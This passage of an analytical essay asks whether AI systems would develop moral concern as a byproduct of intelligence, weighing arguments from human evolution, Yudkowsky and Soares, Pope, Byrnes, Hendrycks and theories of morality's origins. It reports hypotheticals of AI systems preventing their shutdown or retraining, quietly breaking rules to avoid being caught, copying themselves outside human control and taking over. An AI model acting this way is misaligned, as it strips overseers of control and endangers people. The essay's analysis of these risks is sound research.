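Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that training AI systems in simulated tribes, where they would have to cooperate to succeed, would work either. They think that evolution would almost certainly produce different results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage, and that biologists are still exploring guesses about how human kindness arose. They also say that raising an AI system in a human family would not be enough to make it turn out well, because a different kind of mind would react differently to the same upbringing.

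*Human Values Are Contingent* says in a footnote that it would be sad but not shocking if only, say, 1 per cent of alien species were the sort to care about creatures unlike themselves. It still gives a much higher probability to finding such kindness in an alien society than to its appearing spontaneously in an AI trained wholly on synthetic tasks and on predicting human text. The aliens would at least have evolved, and might have lived together and argued about how to treat one another.

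The 1 per cent is an illustration, and they give no figure for AI. The comparison also covers only kindness that appears spontaneously in a system trained entirely to solve tasks and predict text. It does not cover systems like Claude, which Anthropic deliberately trains towards a described character. One reader of *Niceness is unnatural* objected that the accidents of human evolution matter only through the brain design they produced, and that people could study and imitate that design without repeating its history. Even if this succeeded, people would have engineered the moral concern deliberately, so it would not support the hope that intelligence produces moral concern by itself.

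### Contraception and childlessness

Pessimists also use human evolution to argue that a trained mind may end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Biologists measure success in evolution by inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly counts the copies of an individual's genes that reach the next generation through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Selection for fitness gave people a desire for sex. People then found ways to have sex without having children, and some now choose to have none. Monks and nuns give up both sex and children.

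People's taste for sweetness is another example. It evolved because sweet foods were a good source of energy, but people now also enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, summarises the argument that if you know only how selection or training shaped a mind, you know little about what it will want in different circumstances. The review also mentions peacocks, whose giant colourful tails would have been hard to predict.

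In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares agrees that most people want children, but asks whether parents care about their children's genes. If children could move into silicon bodies and leave their DNA behind, most parents would presumably go on loving them, whereas someone who cared about genetic fitness would think that almost everything of value had gone. A fitness maximiser would also gladly accept an offer to be killed and replaced with a being that would use their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. According to an evolutionary psychologist's comment on the essay, researchers have known since the late 1980s that animals, including humans, don't try to maximise fitness, but act on particular adaptations, such as hunger or attachment to children, that tended to raise fitness in the past.

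Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not maximise genetic fitness. His more contentious claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness. Some of the system's aims might overlap with human ones, just as people's love for their children overlaps with fitness. But the small differences would grow as the system gained the power to pursue its aims more thoroughly.

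Moral reflection did not bring people back to what selection had rewarded. People now understand evolution quite well, yet they don't devote their lives to donating sperm and eggs. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people ask what they ought to want, they answer with the values they already have. They expect the same of AI. A system that keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because almost any goal requires good predictions. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will conclude on reflection that keeping this goal is an excellent way to get them. They add that argument does sometimes change human values, as when people came to oppose slavery, but in a messy way that would have been very hard to foresee.

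Moral philosophy goes against what selection rewarded. Someone who decides that distant strangers matter as much as her own children, and gives away half her income, has less to leave to her descendants. A breeder who wanted humans only to multiply would see monasteries and treatises on impartial concern as defects. The developers of an AI system are like this breeder because, unlike natural selection, they care about the result. If they reward the system for fixing software and it develops its own idea of what is right, they did not train for that idea and may or may not like it.

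### Judging the outcome by its own standards

Most people are glad that human evolution produced people who care about strangers rather than people who maximise copies of their genes. But they judge this by values that came from the same evolutionary and cultural history. The cheesecake baker would be just as pleased with the history that gave it its interest in cheesecake. Almost any species that reflected on its values would probably be glad to have them, so human approval of human moral philosophy is weak evidence that the byproducts of selection tend to be good.

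This is also a problem for the pessimists, who call human kindness a "glorious accident". Any species would feel lucky to have its own values, however likely they were to evolve, so feeling lucky does not show that human kindness was unlikely.

Selection produced both human morality and the humans who judge it. If an AI system developed its own morality, humans would be judging values that came from a different process, and they might not like them. The system could reflect on right and wrong, sincerely approve of its conclusions, and still be disastrous by human standards.

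Some people think these standards are too narrow. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), that they do care about other minds, including artificial ones with values nothing like their own. They want a future with room for many kinds of mind, but most possible minds would not, so an AI that took over would probably leave no room for anyone else. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, all different, with nobody there to watch them.

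But even this broad standard is a human one, and only some humans hold it. People who think any careful reasoner would discover the same moral truths will say that humans have better reasons to approve of their moral philosophy than having grown up with it.

### Have humans departed from what selection rewarded?

Kaj Sotala thinks the argument from contraception misdescribes evolution. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target that human minds were supposed to adopt. He gives the example of a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and lets more of them breed. Each copy of the gene variant for light colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for dark colour leaves 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the difference in fitness measures only how strongly he did so. In nature, the traits that selection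 favours also keep changing. Dark moths did better than light ones when soot blackened English cities, and the light ones recovered when the air became cleaner.

By this account, selection gave humans several desires, including desires for sex, for children and for the company of friends, and humans still have them. People have also long limited the number of their children. Sotala cites anthropologists who found that some foraging peoples killed or abandoned a considerable share of their newborns when they could not feed or carry them. In a 2022 study, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. If humans kept their desires even as they became far more capable, an AI trained to care about people might also keep caring about them as it becomes more capable.

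Sotala is right that nobody should expect a mind to adopt fitness as a goal, and he makes it harder to present contraception as a sudden break with human nature. But selection does, in a reasonable sense, favour whatever leads to surviving offspring. The moth breeder could have preferred any colour, whereas in the wild dark moths became common only because they survived better. The pessimists can also agree that human desires have stayed much the same. They argue that the same desires have different results once there are pills and careers, and Sotala accepts this. He rejects only the stronger claim that humans now do something unrecognisably different, and he is cautious about drawing conclusions for AI from this.

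His reply suggests that minds tend to keep what they acquired in training, which mainly helps developers who train for moral concern directly. It gives less support to the hope that moral concern will appear without such training, because by the same reasoning a system rewarded only for correct answers would keep whatever desires had helped it produce them.

Jacob Cannell makes a bolder reply in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell measures evolution's success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape, so it hardly matters that some of them use condoms. If intelligence usually made creatures abandon reproduction, Cannell would also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children, and nobody has found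 any. Cannell admits that this evidence is biased, because nobody would be here to look for ruins if human ancestors had failed in this way.

Critics replied that Cannell had chosen the wrong measure. Within a species, selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if this makes the species smaller. In an example from the discussion, a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others have, but each copy slightly lowers everybody's fertility. If the environment can support only a limited number of animals, the gene will spread through the whole species and might even drive it to extinction. In a follow-up dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell's opponent says that people who knowingly have fewer children than they could are falling short by the measure of relative frequency.

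What could happen next matters more than the argument about measures. Some of Cannell's defenders point out that natural selection corrects errors. Groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population, so later generations may inherit a stronger wish for children. But this correction takes many generations, while culture and technology now change much faster, and it works only as long as selection continues. Developers can correct an AI system as long as they can retrain it or switch it off, but the pessimists worry about a system powerful enough to prevent this.

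Cannell shows that a species can take up moral philosophy and still, so far, do very well by at least one measure of what evolution rewards. An AI system could likewise do some moral reflection and remain very useful to its developers. But Cannell has only one successful case. If developers lost control of an AI system, they could not learn how to regain it from the fact that humans have survived so far.

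### Arguing from one history

The pessimists also have only one example. The many steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's story make the human outcome very unlikely if each step had to happen in just that way, but not if many different paths lead to similar results. A hiker's route may depend on a hundred small choices and still end in the valley because every path on that side of the hill leads there. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* asked for evidence that small changes in a mind's starting point lead to very different values, and another objected that niceness occurs often and reliably in nature. The aliens who calculate kinship in percentages are imaginary, so they show that a different result is conceivable but not how common it would be.

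Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that niceness in nature is usually limited. Male lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of other males so that they can father more of their own. Many animals look after relatives and companions, but only humans are known to have developed the belief that everyone counts, so other species provide little evidence about how likely that belief was to develop.

People have very similar brains, and many grow up in similar societies, yet their values differ a good deal, which is also some evidence for the pessimistic case. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this would worry an engineer who wanted a reliable result. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt that they would have had the same thought later. These are anecdotes, and people are not always good at explaining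 how they came to be who they are. Some moral disagreement also disappears when people learn more facts. For example, legislators of different parties could agree to restrict leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains. But even if half of all moral disagreements were like this, the other half would still show that similar minds can start from similar places and reach different conclusions.

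Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that any policymaker who believes that intelligence tends towards kindness describe the theory to a biologist with a reputation for quiet competence, and listen to the answer. This is good advice, but they also expect biologists to have missed at least one vital cause of human kindness. If nobody knows all the causes, nobody can say how improbable they were. This uncertainty is a good reason not to build a superintelligence on the assumption that it will turn out kind, but it does not show that AI training will not repeat the human outcome. To show that, the pessimists need evidence that the causes of human concern, whatever they were, are missing from the way developers train AI systems.

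## The sceptical case: evolution is the wrong comparison for training a model

Optimists and pessimists both use human evolution to predict what AI training will produce, but draw different conclusions. Sceptics think evolution is a poor guide for either side. Quintin Pope, who studies how AI systems come to have values, makes the most detailed case for this view in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

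Soares expects a "sharp left turn" in AI development, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new subjects but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. People who expect this often cite humans as a precedent. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years, and then their descendants developed farming, mathematics and rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Moral philosophy appeared during the same burst, so Pope's explanation of the burst is also part of an explanation of moral philosophy, though he is not writing about ethics.

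### Learning that dies with the learner

A fox cub starts life knowing very little. It learns where the rabbits are and which dogs to avoid, and when it dies nearly all of this learning disappears. Foxes with slightly better genes leave slightly more cubs, so the mix of genes changes a little in the next generation, but each cub has to learn about rabbits and dogs again.

Selection changes genomes, genomes build brains, and brains do the learning, so selection never edits what an animal has learned. Computer scientists call this a two-level process. The slow outer level sets up the fast inner level and responds only to its final result, which for foxes is the number of surviving cubs.

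Humans keep some of what each generation learns, because parents and teachers pass it on. Pope estimates that culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts twenty years, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, that is still over 100,000 lasting updates per step.

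The estimate treats one update in a brain as worth about one step of evolution. Pope thinks this favours evolution, because a brain probably learns more from each update. But nobody has measured how the two compare, or what share of people's learning survives them, which the estimate puts at one ten-thousandth. The result changes in proportion to both. If the share is only a millionth, culture is about 1,000 times as fast as evolution, which would still be enough to explain a burst.

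To copy evolution, a developer would have to start a huge number of small networks, let each one learn for a long time, measure how well each did, delete them all, and make one small change to the recipe before starting again. Researchers have tried milder versions, such as programs that search for better network designs, but Pope argues that it would never be efficient to spend billions of times more on the networks' learning than on the search over recipes. Gradient-based training edits the learner itself, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Developers often train new models from scratch, but when Pope was writing, each leading model used a multiple of the computing power of the one before. He therefore thought that even perfect reuse of the old training would not have produced anything like the human burst.

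Pope compares people who worry that AI training could repeat evolution to car makers who worry that their cars will explode because cars from a firm called EVO-Inc. did. EVO-Inc. turns out to belong to insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps, so other car makers can learn almost nothing from its explosions. According to Pope, an AI developer would repeat the human burst for the same reasons only by deliberately building an inner learner whose training ignores human values, giving it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and then letting it run unsupervised.

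### What each side loses

If Pope is right, neither camp can rely on its favourite example, human evolution. The fact that humans developed moral philosophy would give no reason to expect the same of AI, and optimists would need to show directly that a network trained to reason well will reason about right and wrong.

Pope's account also offers an answer to Wallace's puzzle of why foragers had brains as good as a philosopher's. He treats people in different environments as separate training runs, in which the same kind of brain learns afresh from different experiences. An Athenian who argued about justice had grown up among people who argued, so he was not applying a hunter's skills to a new subject. His philosophy is therefore weaker evidence that practical skills spread to abstract subjects by themselves. The children Pinker describes, who use words for places to talk about time without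 being taught to, are better evidence.

The same point weakens the pessimists' argument from contraception, because people who use the pill grew up in a world that had it. However, the differences Pope describes between training and evolution do not weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a network will not acquire empathy as humans did, because that argument depends on training being unlike evolution. Pessimists sometimes use evolution as a model of training and sometimes as a contrast to it. They can consistently do both, but they have to explain in each case why the feature they care about does or does not carry over.

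The table sets out the main differences. It includes learning within a human lifetime, which Pope thinks is the better comparison.

| | Natural selection | One human lifetime | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | The connections in one brain | The weights of one network |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation, as surviving offspring | Constantly, from the senses, the body and other people | At every training step, as a score |
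| What passes to the next round | Genes, and in some species learned habits | Whatever the person has not forgotten | All the weights, until developers start a new model |
| What a designer can inspect | There is no designer | Parents and teachers see behaviour | Developers can read every weight but understand only some of what the weights do |
| Life among equals | Yes, in social species | Yes, from early childhood | Usually not, though the model reads a great deal about it |

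Pope has pointed out that being able to adjust a model's weights directly helps developers control it, even if they have no idea how it works inside. In this respect they are much better placed than parents, who cannot directly adjust a child's brain.

The last row matters most for moral reflection. In Singer's account, people began to reason about norms because their companions demanded reasons and could make life unpleasant for anyone who had none. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of such demands, but during most of its training the model has no companions who demand reasons from it.

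### Does one example count for nothing?

After the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave Pope's post first prize in an essay contest, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied with *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He thinks Pope asks for too close a match between evolution and AI training. An inner learner could cause trouble whether or not anyone built it deliberately, and even if it were supervised, as long as the supervision was poor. It would have to be better than the process that made it at the things that matter, but it would not need to do billions of times more learning. Selection did limit some of culture's departures from reproduction, since celibate religious orders could grow only so large, but it has become less effective as culture has changed faster.

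These are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't quite answer Pope's claim about what it would take to repeat the human burst by the same mechanism. Mowshowitz objects more directly that human history can be evidence about AI even if the mechanisms differ. He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. Surely, he argues, everyone would then be less worried about AI, so the actual history should be at least a little worrying. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, its hubcaps would be some evidence of how far to trust car makers.

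Pope argues that the human leap is almost no evidence that learning processes in general tend to produce sudden leaps. As Pope reads Soares, the leap was almost certain if there is such a tendency and almost impossible if there isn't, which would make it very strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks that culture would have produced the leap anyway, so its probability is close to 1 in both cases. Someone who gave the tendency a 10 per cent chance before learning about human history should therefore still give it 10 per cent afterwards. By the same reasoning, Mowshowitz's alternative history was never a serious possibility, so it doesn't matter how reassuring it would have been.

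Pope's method is sound, but it depends on being nearly certain about why humans took off. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that culture alone would not have been enough should learn something from the human case, though less than Soares does. The same calculation applies to moral philosophy. Humans were bound to develop it if intelligence nearly always leads to it, but they were also quite likely to develop it if it needs language, long childhoods and quarrelsome neighbours as well, because they had all of these. The human example therefore does little to help us choose between the two explanations.

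Pope's claim that in other animals all the learning of a generation dies with it is too strong. Young animals of many species learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams for their descendants. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in certain regions of the cortex respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests that a good deal of the brain is available for imitation. A monkey that copies an action learns what to do but not why it works, so it has much less to build on than a person who hears an explanation. Still, if animals could already pass on a fair amount, Pope has to explain why they gained so little from it for so long.

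Perhaps our ancestors lacked anything worth passing on, and the first few useful inventions mattered more than the ability to transmit them. Fire reduced the energy people needed for digestion, and language made it easier to cooperate and to keep a message intact. Moral philosophy may also have depended on inventions such as writing, which let strangers hold an author to her words. If we don't know what set off the burst of human progress, we can't be sure that AI development lacks an equivalent.

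### Long reasoning and absent designers

In 2023 Pope could fairly say that nobody trained AI systems in the two-level way. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, in which a model may work through a problem, trying and abandoning ideas, before a program checks its answer. A reader of Pope's post suggested that this more or less meets his conditions, because the model does a lot of something like learning while it writes and gets a single score at the end, as an animal in effect does when it leaves offspring.

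Another reader replied that the resemblance is limited. Evolution cannot record what an animal saw in its genes, but training can change a model based on its written reasoning as well as the result. The model also keeps its weights after each attempt, including what it learned about human values from text. The same reader expected developers to be tempted to let models reason in some form other than human language, which would make it harder to train on the content of that reasoning.

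The resemblance matters for moral reflection because a program that checks only the answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. A model could stop mid-task to consider whether the task is decent, and the program would neither reward nor punish the thought unless it changed the answer or wasted effort. That leaves some room for unrewarded reflection, much as natural selection left people free to think about justice. But the model starts the next problem without whatever it concluded in the last one, unless training happened to make such thoughts more likely. On its own, a long piece of reasoning is more like the life of an animal that passes on little of what it learns than the history of a society that builds on earlier ideas.

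Pope did expect AI development to acquire something closer to a culture. He thought systems that keep refining their own training data would be riskier than other routes to rapid progress, because strange feedback loops could shift their values away from human ones. This is now plausible, since Anthropic already trains Claude models partly on practice conversations that earlier ones wrote. If a model's moral conclusions get into those conversations, its successors inherit them, so AI systems could develop a tradition of moral thought even if no single model invented one. At least for now, people decide what goes into these conversations, and they have a chance to notice if the tradition develops in a way they dislike.

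Steven Byrnes, who doubts that empathy comes by default, also thinks evolution is a poor comparison. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he compares the human genome to the code that sets up a training run, and a person's lifetime of learning to the run itself. Evolution is then at most like researchers trying out a few different settings. But he thinks Pope's explanation of human progress leaves out too much, because people don't only pass ideas on but also pick out the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new information. They can tell which ideas fit together, and they get better at it with practice. Mathematicians can also have a computer program check a proof, but moral philosophy has no such check, so any progress it makes depends entirely on the judgment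 of those who do it.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about a minor goddess called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them sensible drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, raising puppies, consulting horoscopes and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Byrnes doesn't mention philosophers, but people arguing for the rights of shrimp would presumably surprise Ev too. AI developers also choose the rewards a system learns from, so they may be surprised by what it does, especially if it keeps learning and inventing things for a long time.

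Ev, unlike an AI developer, was absent the whole time. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) uses this difference to reconcile Byrnes with Pope, arguing that the danger comes from loose supervision of a learning process rather than from generations as such. This seems right, and it applies to moral reflection too. A system that developers watch closely is less likely to reach alarming conclusions about ethics, but also less likely to reach better conclusions than its developers have. When people began to argue against slavery, for example, Ev was not there to treat this as a malfunction.

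### Breeding and competition

Selection also happens between models, because companies keep some and drop others. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this could work much like natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success, and none of them requires DNA. AI systems vary, companies copy successful designs, and some systems spread further than others.

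Hendrycks asks readers to imagine companies giving their AI agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, and another must only avoid being caught breaking it. The second will usually do at least as well, since it can do everything the first can and more. If competitors have to match its results, agents like it will spread, even if no one wants selfish AI systems. Companies will also hand over more and more decisions to their agents, because checking everything is slow and their rivals have stopped doing it.

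On this view, moral reflection that lost an agent business would tend to disappear. Hendrycks accepts that selection can produce cooperation, as it did in humans, but he thinks the beneficiaries would mostly be other AI systems. People trade favours with those who can return them, and a very capable system would get as little from humans as humans get from ravens. Family feeling wouldn't help either, because humans are much more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that kinship has not protected cows. So even if competition gave AI systems something like the feelings from which human moral philosophy grew, those feelings might not extend to humans. Singer's escalator was supposed to answer whether reasoning would then extend them.

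Hendrycks thinks it would be reasonable to count on intelligent systems being moral only if moral claims can be true and reason can discover them, acting on the true ones would be good for humans, and systems that know them would choose to act on them. He thinks each of these is possible but none is safe to rely on. For instance, a system that became convinced it ought to maximise pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines.

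The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are too broad to support such a gloomy forecast. They compare AI development to domestication instead. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. What matters is who controls reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

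They think competition need not ruin this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison is encouraging, but an air crash is hard to hide. An AI agent that quietly bends the rules to its owner's advantage may never cause an obvious disaster, and the people it harms may not be its customers. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where customers cannot see the damage or do not mind it.

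Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeding can also have unintended results. Some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous because breeding reawakened a dormant gene, and developers understand the inside of a neural network about as poorly as early plant breeders understood heredity. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human control, competing for computing power and money. A system that deliberately designed its successors would be a different case because it would choose traits as a breeder does, though people might not like its choices.

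Domestication leaves more room than open competition for moral reflection to arise as a byproduct, because breeders can keep a harmless trait that brings them no benefit. If moral reflection comes with general reasoning, developers who want reasoning will get both, just as potato growers got poison they hadn't asked for. But developers can also remove traits they don't like. A farmer wouldn't breed from a sheepdog that refused to herd sheep, and a company might be just as reluctant to keep a system that declined profitable work after thinking hard about its ethics.

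Breeders are also limited by what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that humans select "only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A developer who rewards thoughtful moral answers is likewise selecting for the answers, and may get a system with moral concern or one that has only learned to produce answers that look thoughtful. Developers can look inside a model in some ways that breeders could not look inside a dog, but much of what they select on is still behaviour.

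### Children as the closer comparison

Byrnes's comparison between a lifetime of learning and a training run suggests that human learning is better evidence about AI than prehistory is. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that nobody can work out precisely which selection pressures shaped human values, or how, whereas researchers can observe people acquiring values today and even run experiments. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, described shard theory, which Pope helped to develop, as focusing on what AI training and learning within a human lifetime have in common.

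Training a model has a lot in common with how a child learns. A child's brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear next and adjusts when it is wrong, which is roughly what a network does in pretraining. It also learns from rewards, such as food, comfort and approval, as a model does in reinforcement learning. In both cases, the process repeatedly changes the learner itself, and the learner keeps those changes.

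Within a person's lifetime, moral reflection does seem to be rewarded. When a boy hits his sister, his mother asks him how he would like it. When he shares his sweets, his grandmother tells everyone how kind he is. He learns that "because I wanted it" is a bad answer and that "she had more than me" is a better one, and years later a teacher may give him a good mark for an essay on whether it is ever right to lie. A philosophy student can get degrees, jobs and admiration for the same kind of reasoning. So even if selection never favoured moral philosophy, parents and teachers have rewarded its beginnings in nearly everyone who went on to do it.

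If every philosopher had a long training in giving moral reasons, the existence of philosophers is poor evidence for the optimistic claim that a system trained only on mathematics and code will become one. The closer equivalent of a philosopher's upbringing is the training developers deliberately give a model in how to behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour helped much more in this training when they included the reasons for it.

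So if the lifetime comparison is right, deliberate training can do more than the pessimists think, but things will go less well without it than the optimists expect. A serious weakness of the comparison is that children don't start from nothing. Praise works on a child because she already wants people to approve of her, and Byrnes thinks that our most cherished values ultimately come from innate drives, including social ones. A model needs no such wish, because training changes its weights directly. Developers can therefore teach it moral talk even if it has never cared what anyone thought of it. Nobody has raised a human child like that, so children cannot show how it turns out.

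Praise also explains how parents pass moral reasoning to their children better than it explains how moral reasoning began. Someone must have been the first to question a custom that everyone around them had praised them for keeping. Whether they gained anything by doing so is a question about human history.

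## Was moral reflection really unrewarded in human history?

Moral reflection may have been rewarded in human history, since arguing about norms could have helped people to find partners, escape punishment or win followers. If so, human history shows only that moral reflection appears where something rewards it, and not that it arises as a byproduct of selection for reasoning, as the optimistic argument assumes. Our ancestors would then be a poor guide to a system whose training rewards only correct answers.

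### Darwin's two ingredients

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin explained conscience as a combination of social instincts and a highly developed intellect. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them a little and do them small services. Horses nibble each other where it itches, and one of Darwin's correspondents had seen crows feeding blind companions. An animal can do all this without a conscience. When a Newfoundland dog drags a child out of the water, it does something good, but Darwin would not call it moral, because he kept that word for beings who can compare their past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them.

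Darwin thought people can't help making such comparisons. Suppose a hungry man steals his neighbour's food. Once he has eaten, he can hardly remember how strong his hunger was, but he never stops caring about his companions or wanting their good opinion. Each time he thinks of the theft, he compares his faint memory of hunger with these lasting feelings and regrets what he did. Darwin imagined the same thing happening to a swallow that leaves her nestlings to die because her urge to migrate has become too strong. If she could not stop picturing them after she arrived, she would be in agony.

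So the man remembers the theft because of his intellect, but he regrets it only because he also has social instincts. With other instincts, he would regret other things. Darwin gave the extreme example of people who grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, he wrote. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would have a conscience, which would trouble them when they let a brother live.

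The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had killed infant girls for the same purpose, so he doubted that the bee would be milder. This does not answer Sidgwick's objection, which was about what a thoughtful bee would conclude rather than what people had done. But Sidgwick's confidence may have come from human sympathies that the bee would not share.

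Darwin's other evidence that conscience depends on upbringing came from a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man on the magistrate's farm had lost a wife to disease and felt bound to kill a woman of a distant tribe in return. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed on the farm for months, grew very thin and complained that his wife's spirit haunted him. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said he had carried out the killing. This is second-hand colonial testimony and deserves some caution, but it describes a man who felt guilty because he had not killed.

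Darwin thought sympathy began inside the tribe and that reason helped to widen it. Once tribes joined into nations, he argued, a man needed only the simplest reasoning to see that he should extend his sympathy to fellow citizens he had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" kept him from extending it to everyone. Kindness to animals came last. Darwin thought it arose "incidentally" as people's sympathies grew more tender, and that once a few people practised and honoured it, the young learned it from their example. He gave natural selection little or no part in this, because he did not think people who were kind to animals had done better in the struggle for life.

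Darwin supports the idea that wide moral concern is a byproduct, but he attributes it to intellect and social instincts together. A system with only the intellect might review its past actions as thoroughly as a person would, yet find fault only with its wrong answers.

### What selection may have favoured directly

Later researchers have argued that selection favoured particular parts of moral thought as well as the instincts underneath. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) proposes that fairness evolved because people can often choose whom they cooperate with. Suppose two people can net twelve fish together, and there are plenty of other partners about as good. A man who keeps eight fish and offers four will soon lose his partners to somebody who offers six, while a man who keeps four and offers eight will be popular but others will take advantage of him.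 The best policy is to offer an equal share, and people who felt that an equal share was right would have followed it without having to calculate.

Experiments with games about property, mutual help and punishment support this. People dividing money in these games tend to aim for an impartial split that takes account of each person's effort and talent. Preschool children can take merit into account too. One study that Baumard and colleagues cite found that cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, give better service when they have to compete for customers. That supports the general mechanism, but it also shows that an animal can treat its partners well without an idea of justice.

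Partner choice explains why people care about fairness towards those who could walk away, but not why they would care about someone too ill to fish, a slave who cannot leave, or a cow. Warneken makes a related objection in *From partner choice to equity*, that human fairness characteristically sets merit aside to help those in need. Roberts (2013) suggests in *Competitive morality* that people compete to look like desirable partners, which could make it worthwhile to be more than fair. On that view, even a fine speech about justice might have benefited the speaker by making him look good, whether or not he meant it.

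The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues in *Moral Origins* (2012) that morality evolved mainly through punishment. Members of hunting bands had weapons and could gang up on a bully or a cheat. They mocked him, shunned him, drove him away and sometimes killed him. In his account, people who absorbed the group's rules and felt bad about breaking them therefore left more descendants than people who could not control themselves. His evidence comes from descriptions of recent foragers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, people belittle a good hunter's kill so that he will not grow proud, and in one case a whole community joined in killing a man who had already killed several people. Recent foragers are not our ancestors, but they live in a similar way, and such reports come from several continents.

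Boehm's theory explains conscience and the rules against bullying well. It explains moral reflection less well, because a group that punishes rule-breakers will probably also punish people who ask whether the rules are good, as Athens punished Socrates. A member of a hunting band who doubted one of its customs would often have been wise to keep quiet.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the important change came when humans had to get their food together or go hungry. Two people who hunt together form a "we" with a shared goal, and each has a role. The standard for driving the animal is the same whichever of them does it. He thinks this taught early humans to see themselves as one person among others, and that larger groups later turned the standards of a role into norms for everybody. He and his colleagues tested part of this with pairs of three-year-olds, using an apparatus that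 divided rewards unequally. The child who got more usually shared to even out the split if the two had worked together for the rewards, but did so much less often if the rewards were already there when they arrived. Chimpanzees did not share more after working together.

This theory comes closer than the others to explaining why moral reasons are general. When the woman in Singer's story says that great warriors deserve more nuts, she is using a standard that applies to anyone who fills the role. But the standard covers only people who share the goal, so Tomasello's hunters have no reason to apply it to hunters in the next valley, who compete with them for the same animals.

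Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge whether others' arguments deserve belief. This would explain why people find support for what they already think more easily than objections to it, a habit that is a flaw when they reason alone but does less harm in an argument, where others supply the objections. In a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, only about one person in ten finds the answer alone, but groups who talk it over get it right most of the time.

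If Mercier and Sperber are right, moral argument is the kind of thing reasoning is for, since people constantly need to persuade each other about shares and duties. But selection would have favoured winning those arguments, and the theory doesn't obviously explain why a woman reasoning alone would persuade herself to give up half her income. It may explain this indirectly. Listeners who believed every clever speaker would have come to harm, so people had to be able to recognise a good argument, and anyone who can do that will sometimes meet a good argument against her own interests.

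Together, these theories explain most of what happens when Singer's early humans share out nuts, since companions demand reasons and punish or avoid people who have none. They do not explain why anyone came to give moral weight to outsiders who could not join in, punish or argue back. Selection would have favoured moral talk, but there is no evident reason it would have favoured extending concern to these outsiders.

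### Why moral philosophy came so late

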